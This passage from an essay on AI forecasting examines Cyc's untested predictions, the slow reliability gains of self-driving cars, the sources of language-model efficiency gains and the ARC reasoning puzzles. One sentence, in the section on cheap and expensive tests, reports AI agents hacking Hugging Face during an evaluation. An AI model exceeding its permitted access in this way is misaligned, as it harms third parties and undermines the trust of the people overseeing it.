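The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends Cyc more broadly. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, he says that every young AI researcher should know about Cyc, because machines still have to represent common sense and reason about it. He does not expect Cyc to replace language models. In 2023, the year Lenat died, he and Lenat published a paper on combining the two. Such a hybrid is attractive because Cyc can list the assertions behind a conclusion, so a person can find and correct a faulty one, which is very hard to do with a language model.

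This may well be a good reason to keep explicit reasoning in AI, but it does not make Lenat's forecast correct. He expected the hand-built knowledge base to make reading possible. In a hybrid, the language model would do the reading, and it gained that ability without the knowledge base.

### A test that could have come earlier

The 1985 paper set eight goals, said how to measure progress towards each, and discussed what failure would mean. But most of the measures concerned the knowledge base itself. For instance, the team tracked how many new common-sense entries each article required, and expected the average to fall from dozens in autumn 1985 to about one entry for every ten articles. By 1989 Lenat could report that each new fact took less and less work to enter, which he found comforting, but this didn't show that Cyc could do anything new.

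The eighth goal did concern ability. The team would connect Cyc to other AI programs and see whether they performed better. If they did not, according to the paper, Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve". Lenat and Feigenbaum likewise believed that a program's rate of learning stays almost flat until it knows a great deal. On that theory, years without improvement were to be expected, so disappointing results could not count against it until Cyc reached the predicted size or date. After 1994 had passed, Lenat wrote that Cyc was moving towards the transition point and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

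The team could have run a better test, because the forecast was that adding knowledge by reading would come to take less of a person's time than typing it in. Each year they could have given Cyc some new articles, timed how long a person needed to correct what it extracted, and divided that time by the number of correct new assertions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1988 an assertion took 10 minutes by hand and 100 minutes by reading. For reading to match typing in 1994, the time per assertion had to fall tenfold in six years, which at a steady rate means about 32 minutes by 1991. A result of 90 minutes in 1991 would not have refuted the theory, since the fall might have come suddenly, but Lenat would have had to say how large Cyc needed to be before the fall began.

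The team could also have removed half the assertions at random and run the reading test again. If Cyc read about as well with half its knowledge, there would have been little reason to expect much from doubling it. Lenat and Feigenbaum had this sort of evidence for Dendral, where they could count the structures left after each batch of rules, and DARPA's speech researchers had their yearly tests. Lenat's 1989 and 1995 papers report nothing comparable for Cyc. Later it became even harder for outsiders to judge the project. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, and complained that Cycorp, the company that took over the project, was secretive.

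## Self-driving cars, a funded engineering problem that was still slow

Developers of self-driving cars had far more money than Lenat's team, and they faced a hard test every time they put a car on the road, while Lenat's team could go for years without one for Cyc. By the mid-2010s, many of these developers also thought they had the ideas they needed and only had to make the cars reliable. If money closes engineering gaps quickly, it should have closed this one, but most Americans still cannot hail a robotaxi, even though Google started work in 2009.

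### From desert races to paying passengers

DARPA, whose driverless vehicle of the 1980s had failed, returned to the problem with prize races. In March 2004 vehicles with nobody aboard had to cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best travelled just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, with Stanford's finishing first. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a closed air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars. Six vehicles finished. After this progress, it was reasonable to expect products fairly soon.

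Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, according to an NBC News report that Human Progress reprinted, and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. Carmakers and startups followed, and several announced target dates for self-driving cars.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Some Phoenix residents rode with a safety driver from 2017; Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in late 2020 |
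| Ford, 2016: a driverless ride-hailing car in high volume by 2021 | Argo AI, the startup building the system, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not show such a drive by the deadline |
| General Motors, 2017: robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise took public passengers in San Francisco from 2022; GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
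| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small pilot in 2025 |

The industry had spent around $100 billion by 2022, according to rough estimates. Waymo alone has raised about $27 billion since 2020, including the $16 billion round that Waymo (2026) announced in February. Most of its early rivals had left by then. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units in 2021, and Apple gave up its car project in 2024. Investors once valued Cruise at $30 billion. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the service never recovered.

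Waymo kept going and is now growing fast. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 500,000 a week by March 2026. In late October the company still reported more than 500,000 a week, now across 15 metropolitan areas, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, points out that Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet. The service is still tiny compared with ordinary driving. All of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026, about 270 million, are roughly one ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a single year.

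Waymo calculates that over those miles its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (841 fewer), and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. This implies that its cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, or one every 1.5 million miles instead of one every 260,000.

Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result. The Los Angeles Times independently reviewed federal crash reports in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Crashes involving Waymo cars in the county tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but about 80% of those reported in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. This fits Waymo's claim that serious crashes are rare, but it cannot confirm the 82% figure, which depends on how often people would have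 crashed on the same roads.

### The arithmetic of added reliability

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, attributed the slowness to a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each further nine means a tenfold cut in failures, and in Karpathy's experience each takes about the same amount of work. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

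Demonstrations are misleading because a car that completes only nine trips in ten still gives nine visitors in ten a perfect ride. In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars, which drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. The later nines are also much harder for outsiders to notice. Over 1,000 trips, going from one nine to two prevents 90 failures, while going from three to four takes the same work and prevents about one.

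Human drivers set a very high standard. A car that drove 99.99% of its miles without an injury crash would have one every 10,000 miles, about 26 times as often as a person by Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's impressive 82% reduction is only about three-quarters of a nine beyond the human level, where each nine is a tenfold reduction in crashes.

Each nine also takes longer to check. Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars average at least a million miles between failures of a given kind. If the true average were exactly a million, the chance of driving three million miles without a failure would be e^(−3), or about 5%. So three million miles without a failure would give the developer 95% confidence that the true average is better than a million. In general, a developer needs to drive three times the distance it claims without a failure. The table applies this rule to cars that average 25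 miles an hour day and night, so 100 of them cover 60,000 miles a day.

| Miles between failures | Failure-free miles needed | 100 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 12 hours | about 1 hour |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 days | 12 hours |
| 1 million | 3 million | 50 days | 5 days |
| 10 million | 30 million | 16 months | 50 days |
| 100 million | 300 million | 14 years | 16 months |

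A car that only just meets the standard will nearly always fail this test, so developers need to beat the standard comfortably or drive many more test miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation for deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and showing that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. At the time, the most any developer had driven was about 1.3 million miles, over several years (Fortune, 2016). Even without a failure, that distance could show only that failures came less often than once in about 430,000 miles. *Driving to Safety* came out in April 2016, months before Ford and Musk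 made their forecasts for 2021 and 2017, so anyone could have known that the evidence would take a long time to collect.

Money speeds up the testing, since ten times as many cars collect the miles ten times as fast, but it helps less with the repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each nine takes a year of fixing followed by the test in the table. Going from 1,000 miles between failures to 10 million would then take 5.5 years with 100 cars and about 4.2 years with 1,000, because the fixing would still take four years. More cars would help much more with the next nine, which would take almost 15 years with 100 cars and less than two and a half with 1,000.

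Developers use simulators and learn from near misses and minor bumps, which happen much more often than deaths. They don't wait for formal proof of one nine before working on the next. But early on they could not simply buy more miles, because a car that isn't yet safe needs a paid safety driver. Some problems also appear only after a great deal of driving. Waymo estimates that its 270 million miles equal more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, so a situation that a person meets once in a lifetime has come up about 300 times.

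### Whether it was only engineering

Self-driving cars are a less clear example of an engineering problem because the methods changed along the way. The early cars used separate modules to find vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data, predict where they would go, and choose a path largely by hand-written rules. Google started in 2009, three years before a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals at recognising objects in photographs and led most researchers to switch to such networks. The project therefore began without the method that later became standard for perception, and Google's managers could not have scheduled that advance.

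More recently, some developers have moved to end-to-end driving, in which one network learns from recordings to turn camera images directly into driving decisions. In early 2024 Tesla released software that, by its own account, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with such a network. The idea dates back to at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon described a small neural network that steered a van from camera images. Like backpropagation, it needed more data and faster computers to become practical.

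It isn't clear that end-to-end learning was necessary. Waymo, the leading American operator, got its service running with extra sensors, detailed maps and much expert knowledge built into the software. Karpathy expects Tesla's approach to scale better, though he says this "will still have to play out". Waymo doesn't treat all the remaining work as routine, either. Drago Anguelov, one of its vice presidents, said in 2021 that getting machine learning to handle cases with almost no examples was "still an open research problem".

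Driving was therefore mostly an engineering gap, but closing it took at least one large advance from outside the field. Developers at the time knew what the cars got wrong, but they were much worse at estimating how many kinds of rare failure they had yet to encounter. Misjudging that number can by itself make an engineering forecast wrong by a decade.

### Karpathy's comparison with AI agents

Karpathy told Patel that it would take about a decade before a company could use AI agents like employees or interns. He thought they still lacked several cognitive abilities, and the march of nines was a further reason to expect slow progress. At Tesla's pace of roughly two years per nine, going from a demonstration that works 90% of the time to one that works 99.9999% of the time would take a similar period, between 8 and 13 years. Karpathy described his own estimate as a feeling based on about 15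 years of watching other people's predictions, and did not derive it from Tesla's pace.

Patel objected that much of the decade spent on cars may have gone into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have when they start on a new job. Using them in a new field might then resemble taking a finished robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models really have already. Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", but he didn't accept that mistakes in software are harmless. A bad error in production code can expose the personal data of millions of people, and an agent that writes code all day will reach its rare errors much sooner than a driver will.

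In November 2025 Karpathy still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Alberto (2026) reported in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* that Karpathy joined the company in May to use its model Claude to speed up pretraining research.

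The Decoder exaggerated in calling this a complete reversal. In October Karpathy was already using coding agents every day and calling them extremely impressive. When he said they "just don't work", he meant that they couldn't do an employee's whole job. He misjudged how soon they would be good enough to write most of his code. Even after the change, he warned that they made subtle conceptual errors and built on wrong assumptions without checking them. A year after the interview, he wrote that most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift", while a small group saw "the curve going vertical", according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

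A small drop in errors at each step could explain why agents became useful so suddenly. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. An agent can also be useful at lower reliability than a robotaxi if a programmer can throw away a bad result and try again, because a passenger can't undo a crash.

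### Cheap tests and expensive ones

A month after the interview, Karpathy described why software is easier to improve. He wrote that for a model to practise a task, the task must be resettable (another attempt can begin), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (a computer can score each attempt). Driving on real roads meets all three conditions poorly, and simulators help only as far as they resemble real streets.

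Coding often does well on all three. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, head of the software company Shopify, used an agent to speed up a program that hundreds of people had been improving for 20 years. In about two days the agent ran around 120 experiments, with 974 automatic tests to catch anything it broke, and made the program 53% faster on its benchmarks. A failed experiment wasted some computing time. Trying a difficult junction 120 times with a car would take 120 drives, and a mistake on any of them could hurt someone.

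This is a good reason to expect faster progress from agents than from cars, at least in work that a computer can check. But testing agents is not always safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during what was meant to be an evaluation, and Karpathy noted in the autumn that people were still working out what had happened.

Other work is more like driving. Wiblin (2026) describes an experiment in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counts the gap between clean tasks and messy ones like these among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. A café can't be reset after a bad week. A developer with more money could open more cafés, as Waymo put more cars on the road, but each would still need months of trading to show whether its manager was any good.

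## Where language-model efficiency gains since 2012 came from

Researchers can measure progress in language models by how much computation it takes to train one to a given standard, and that amount has fallen enormously since 2012. The drop may have come from hundreds of small improvements, in which case a company that hires more researchers can expect further reductions. But two or three large ideas may account for most of it, and then anyone who extends the trend is assuming that somebody will have another large idea.

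### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

**Algorithmic efficiency** is the inverse of the training compute that a model needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Researchers measure compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). If a design from 2020 needed 10^20 FLOP to reach some test score and a design from 2022 needs 10^19, efficiency rose tenfold in two years. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which came out five years earlier. The newer model took as much compute to train and does much better on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. From this, Epoch calculates that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

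Researchers commonly estimate the rate of efficiency gains from a larger set of models in two ways. One is to pick a capability level and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. Few models sit at any given level, so these estimates are noisy, and one was 30,000-fold a year. The other is to fit a statistical model to the compute, performance and release dates of many systems, and attribute to better algorithms any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which adds up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

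That number is uncertain, as Ho explains in the Epoch post. His statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which is false, and a critic has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The error bars on published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho still thinks the rate is probably several-fold a year, because estimates from different methods all support that.

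He also noticed that the fast estimates are hard to reconcile with the models' designs. His best guess for the current rate, counting all kinds of training, is tenfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. But both are transformers, and their designs don't look different enough to explain that large a gain.

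### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a modern model with its older equivalent, retraining the model, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

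In a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), no single change made much difference. The biggest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalising the signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. A newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a better way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Different schedules for slowing learning during training changed the result by less than 5%.

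The gains also overlapped, so testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old parts back into the model at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, rather than the 3.55-fold predicted by multiplying the separate effects. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T because each car's parts suit one another.

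At this small scale, the complete modern package was 7.9 times as efficient as the kind of model that researchers used in 2012. For improvements that they couldn't easily test, the team took estimates from the literature: about twofold for mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each word), threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. These multiply to just under tenfold, which brings the total gain to about 76-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year for eleven years. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

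### How the transformer's advantage grows

The team's explanation is that some improvements help larger models more. They call these **scale-dependent innovations**, and their main example is the transformer.

Before 2017, the standard language model was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer instead compares each piece directly with all the earlier ones, and during training it can process the whole passage at once. Ho and colleagues estimated that the switch to transformers was equivalent to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, according to MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*. At the rate of progress they estimated, that is a little under an eightfold gain in efficiency.

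Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly the loss fell as compute increased. In their latest revision, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about 14% for an LSTM and about 19% for an early transformer. An LSTM would need 21 times the compute to get the same 19% cut. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute, even without further improvements to the transformer.

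The size of the gap follows from two measurements. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which appeared before the revision, puts the transformer's advantage at 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. So a hundredfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by 28 ÷ 6, or about 4.7. If the advantage grows as a power of compute, the exponent is log(4.7) ÷ log(100), or about 0.33:

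advantage ≈ 6 × (compute ÷ 10^15)^0.33

The formula agrees with one of the paper's extrapolations. Forethought reports an advantage of about 91-fold at the compute of the first transformers in 2017, and the formula gives the same figure at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, a plausible amount of compute for a single model at the time.

It agrees less well with the revised paper at larger scale. In that paper, the avoidable loss falls as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.089 for early transformers. The compute a transformer needs to match an LSTM is therefore proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 0.067 ÷ 0.089, or about 0.75, so the transformer's advantage grows only as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.25. The table starts both versions at a 6-fold advantage.

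| Training compute (FLOP) | Advantage with exponent 0.33 | Advantage with exponent 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 28 | 19 |
| 10^19 | 130 | 60 |
| 10^21 | 610 | 190 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 (the paper's 2023 budget) | 1,440 | 360 |
| 10^23 | 2,850 | 600 |

The revised paper gives a 352-fold gain for 2023, almost exactly what the lower exponent predicts. The higher exponent gives a gain four times as large, although the two curves differ by less than a factor of two at 10^17 FLOP, which is about the most compute the LSTM experiments used.

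### The Chinchilla correction and the total

The other scale-dependent innovation corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. By their rule, a thousandfold increase should make the model about 155 times larger and the training text only about 6 times longer. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained many models, including Chinchilla, and found that the text should grow at least as fast as the model. By their equations, the same increase should make the model 23 times larger and the text 44 times longer.

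The two rules give nearly equal results at 10^20 FLOP. The formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix gives a correction of about 1.2-fold there, 3.7-fold at the 2023 budget and nearly 18-fold at 10^24 FLOP.

In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues said they could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. The later revision accounts for a 3,360-fold gain, the product of factors of 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 from everything that doesn't depend on scale. Ho's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times that revised total.

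Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, so that a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The transformer then accounts for 72% of the revised total and the Chinchilla correction for 16%. Together the two ideas account for 88%, close to the 90% in the abstract, so their share hardly changed even though the revision halved the total.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

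The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, but the conclusions concern models that used at least 100,000 times as much compute. Extrapolating that far magnifies any error in the slopes. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Readers also can't measure the slope reliably from the graph. Epoch AI read the earlier version's advantage as 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Those readings imply an exponent of 0.42 and an advantage of about 13,600-fold at 10^23, nearly five times the figure implied by Forethought's pair of numbers.

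The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each design but say that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope.

There may be more than two scale-dependent innovations. The paper puts the gain from mixture-of-experts at a constant twofold, but Forethought cites two other studies that found the gain keeps growing with compute, one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. These estimates disagree badly, but if either is roughly right, mixture-of-experts also accounts for a good share of the efficiency gains.

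Small improvements may also add up to more than the ablations suggest. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) examines a public contest to train a copy of the small GPT-2 as fast as possible. From the contest, he inferred a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while his own experiments predicted only 2.85-fold for the same period. He thinks some of the contest's tricks work only on that benchmark or at that size, but also that his team probably missed some innovations. In the contest's track for a slightly larger model, most new records improved modestly on the previous one.

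None of this changes the observation that a transformer gains more from extra compute than an LSTM does, though the figure of 352 could easily be 100 or 1,500.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments can't measure the contribution of better text. Others, including Beren Millidge (2025) in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, think it contributed most. Millidge argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading when it covers everything that extra compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily, pay experts to write examples, and have larger models produce text for smaller ones to learn from. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one in this way, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute.

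Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy, tested the idea with a co-author in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took one publicly known model design and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements raised efficiency 12-fold for text and 3.7-fold for model design.

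The result contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less than it seems to. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison excludes the largest change in design. They also trained each model with close to the best balance of model size and training text, which removes most of the Chinchilla correction. They measured the remaining gains, and the ablations had also found that design contributed little to those. The two sets of gains also overlap. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, but Patel and Han's joint figure of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over the six years.

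Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on what is measured. A model trained on educational text will score well on multiple-choice questions for its compute, even if it hasn't become much better at predicting text in general. Ho's 2024 estimate and Gundlach's experiments both concern prediction. Steven Byrnes makes this distinction in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) while trying to explain how nanochat, a small model by Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for one six-hundredth of the training cost. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software tuned to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. He chose these numbers so that they would multiply to 600, and he says he is no expert on training language models.

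Data quality may matter less at the frontier. A small model has limited capacity, so its developer has to choose training data carefully, while Patel and Han suspect that a very large model can absorb almost anything. Forethought cites a study that found it is best not to filter data at all when there is enough compute. Gundlach, however, thinks that much of the apparent gain since GPT-2 came from using text better. OpenAI had apparently repeated the same text about ten times in training, and he suspects that better text alone produced a two- to fourfold gain.

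Ho thinks data and scale-dependent ideas both matter, but finds neither explanation fully satisfactory. He points out that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent ideas do. If better data was the cause, a good part of recent progress came from work that money can buy. According to Ho, Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by last August. But most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same stock of web pages, and developers can filter a fixed stock only so many times.

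### What the two large ideas cost to find

Discovering the transformer took little compute. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight graphics processors. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10^23 FLOP, some 2,600 times as much.

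The difference makes sense because each idea begins to matter at a different scale. At 10^19 FLOP the transformer's advantage was already large, so a modest experiment could reveal it. Kaplan's mistake had almost no effect until training runs grew well beyond 10^20 FLOP, and finding it meant training many big models. Byrnes suggests that this is why it survived until 2022, and that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. In this case more resources did lead to the insight, because bigger budgets made the mistake expensive and funded the experiments that exposed it.

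It's much less clear that more money would have brought the transformer sooner. A lab that could afford one good machine could have run the published experiments. More funding might have helped by paying more people to try more designs, but nobody could have planned when the transformer would be invented. Barnett's figure covers only published experiments, so it leaves out earlier failures, and nobody knows how much those cost.

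Most innovations in his catalogue resemble the transformer in this respect. Researchers could still have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation to check. Some of these nine were ways of spreading training over many machines, so they needed hundreds of processors for a short time, and two needed more than a thousand. Among the rest of the 36, the compute used in development grew about 2.5-fold a year.

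### A rare idea or a growing budget

One interpretation of these results is that most of the gain came from a rare idea, the transformer. On the revised figures, an LSTM in 2023 would have needed about 350 times the compute to match a transformer. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the transformer's advantage was equivalent to about four years of growth, and it increases as training runs get larger. LSTMs also improved with compute, unlike the expert systems of the 1980s, so the extrapolation suggests that without transformers, progress would have been delayed rather than stopped. But the extrapolation counts only FLOP, and in practice progress might have stopped anyway, because an LSTM has to read its text in order and developers would have struggled to spread the training over tens of thousands of chips.

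The other reading is that the idea produced such large gains only because compute budgets grew. Forethought puts the efficiency gain by 2025 at 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but at 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Developers also needed a great deal of ordinary engineering to use such budgets. Patel and Han argue that most work on model design since 2019 was valuable mainly because it let training runs grow without breaking down or running out of memory, and efficiency figures mostly don't capture this.

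Both readings are right about the past, since the gain needed both the idea and the budget. They differ over what to expect if either new ideas or budget growth stops. In the comments on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the paper, one reader concluded that better algorithms would do little without more hardware. Another replied that if two ideas brought 91% of the gains, nobody can say what a third would bring.

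Steady efficiency gains don't show that researchers are producing ideas steadily, though people often argue that they do. Byrnes imagines a world that adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes nothing except the size of its models. Ho's method would still record algorithmic progress every year. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer.

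Forethought is more hopeful about what a large budget can do, because larger experiments may make good ideas easier to recognise. In 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat a well-tuned LSTM too clearly for anyone to overlook. Larger experiments help in this way only with ideas that somebody has already thought to try.

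## Reasoning models and the first two ARC tests

In late 2024 language models gained an ability that years of larger training runs had barely improved. OpenAI previewed o1 that September and announced o3 in December. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The change was easiest to see on a set of puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had published five years earlier. Chollet had said in advance what he thought AI lacked and how the problem might be solved, so we can compare his ideas with what worked.

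### The puzzles and the argument behind them

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new input and get every cell right. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but the invented puzzle below has only one row, with a red cell (R), a blue cell (B) and blanks.

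| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | R · · B | · · R B |
| Demonstration 2 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Demonstration 3 | B · · R | B R · · |
| Test | · B · · · R | ? |

A solver might first guess that red moves two cells to the right. That fits demonstration 1, but in demonstration 2 red moves three cells. "Red moves right until it touches blue" fits both but fails on demonstration 3, where red moves left. "Red moves towards blue until they touch" fits all three and gives · B R · · · as the answer.

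A stranger rule also fits all three demonstrations: leave blue where it is and reverse the order of all the other cells. This rule gives R B · · · · instead. Most people would never consider it, because they see red as an object that moves until it hits something. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) called such assumptions Core Knowledge and listed the ones his puzzles rely on, which concern objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world.

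Chollet designed the puzzles because he thought AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks. People have to learn chess, so playing it well is evidence of a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program's skill is mostly evidence of its programmers' intelligence. He argued that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a known task. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks that are new to it, so his test had to use tasks that nobody could practise. He avoided generating the puzzles with a program, since developers could work out how the program made them, and he kept 200 of the 1,000 secret.

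He believed that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, could make much progress. He guessed that a solver would need a special programming language with Core Knowledge built in. The solver would search for short programs that fitted the demonstrations and submit the outputs of the best three. (The rules then allowed three answers per puzzle, and now allow two.) He called his claims highly speculative and warned that solvers might find unintelligent shortcuts.

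For four years the scores seemed to support Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 5% in 2024. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written for ARC Prize, the foundation that runs competitions on the puzzles, he attributed the low scores to how language models work. He said they stored millions of small procedures and retrieved the one that fit a prompt, but could not combine them into a new one for a new task. If so, more pretraining would never have closed the gap, and an idea was missing. But he also noted that simple programs that tried combinations of grid operations had reached up to 50% years earlier, so many of the puzzles that language models were failing could evidently be solved without much intelligence.

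Some people still read the low scores as a sign that neural networks lack a basic concept. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* says that the networks' "persistent difficulty" with ARC is to be expected of systems not designed to combine concepts systematically. The claim of persistent difficulty was already out of date when the paper appeared in March 2026, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 96% on ARC-AGI-1 by then.

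### How test-time compute works

**Test-time compute** is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. The simplest way to use more of it is to have the model write out its reasoning. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a short piece of text) it produces, so a model that must answer at once has little chance to test a guess. If it writes out a chain of reasoning first, everything it has written becomes input for the next step. It can write down the rule that red moves two cells, check it against demonstration 2, and try another rule if the two conflict. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

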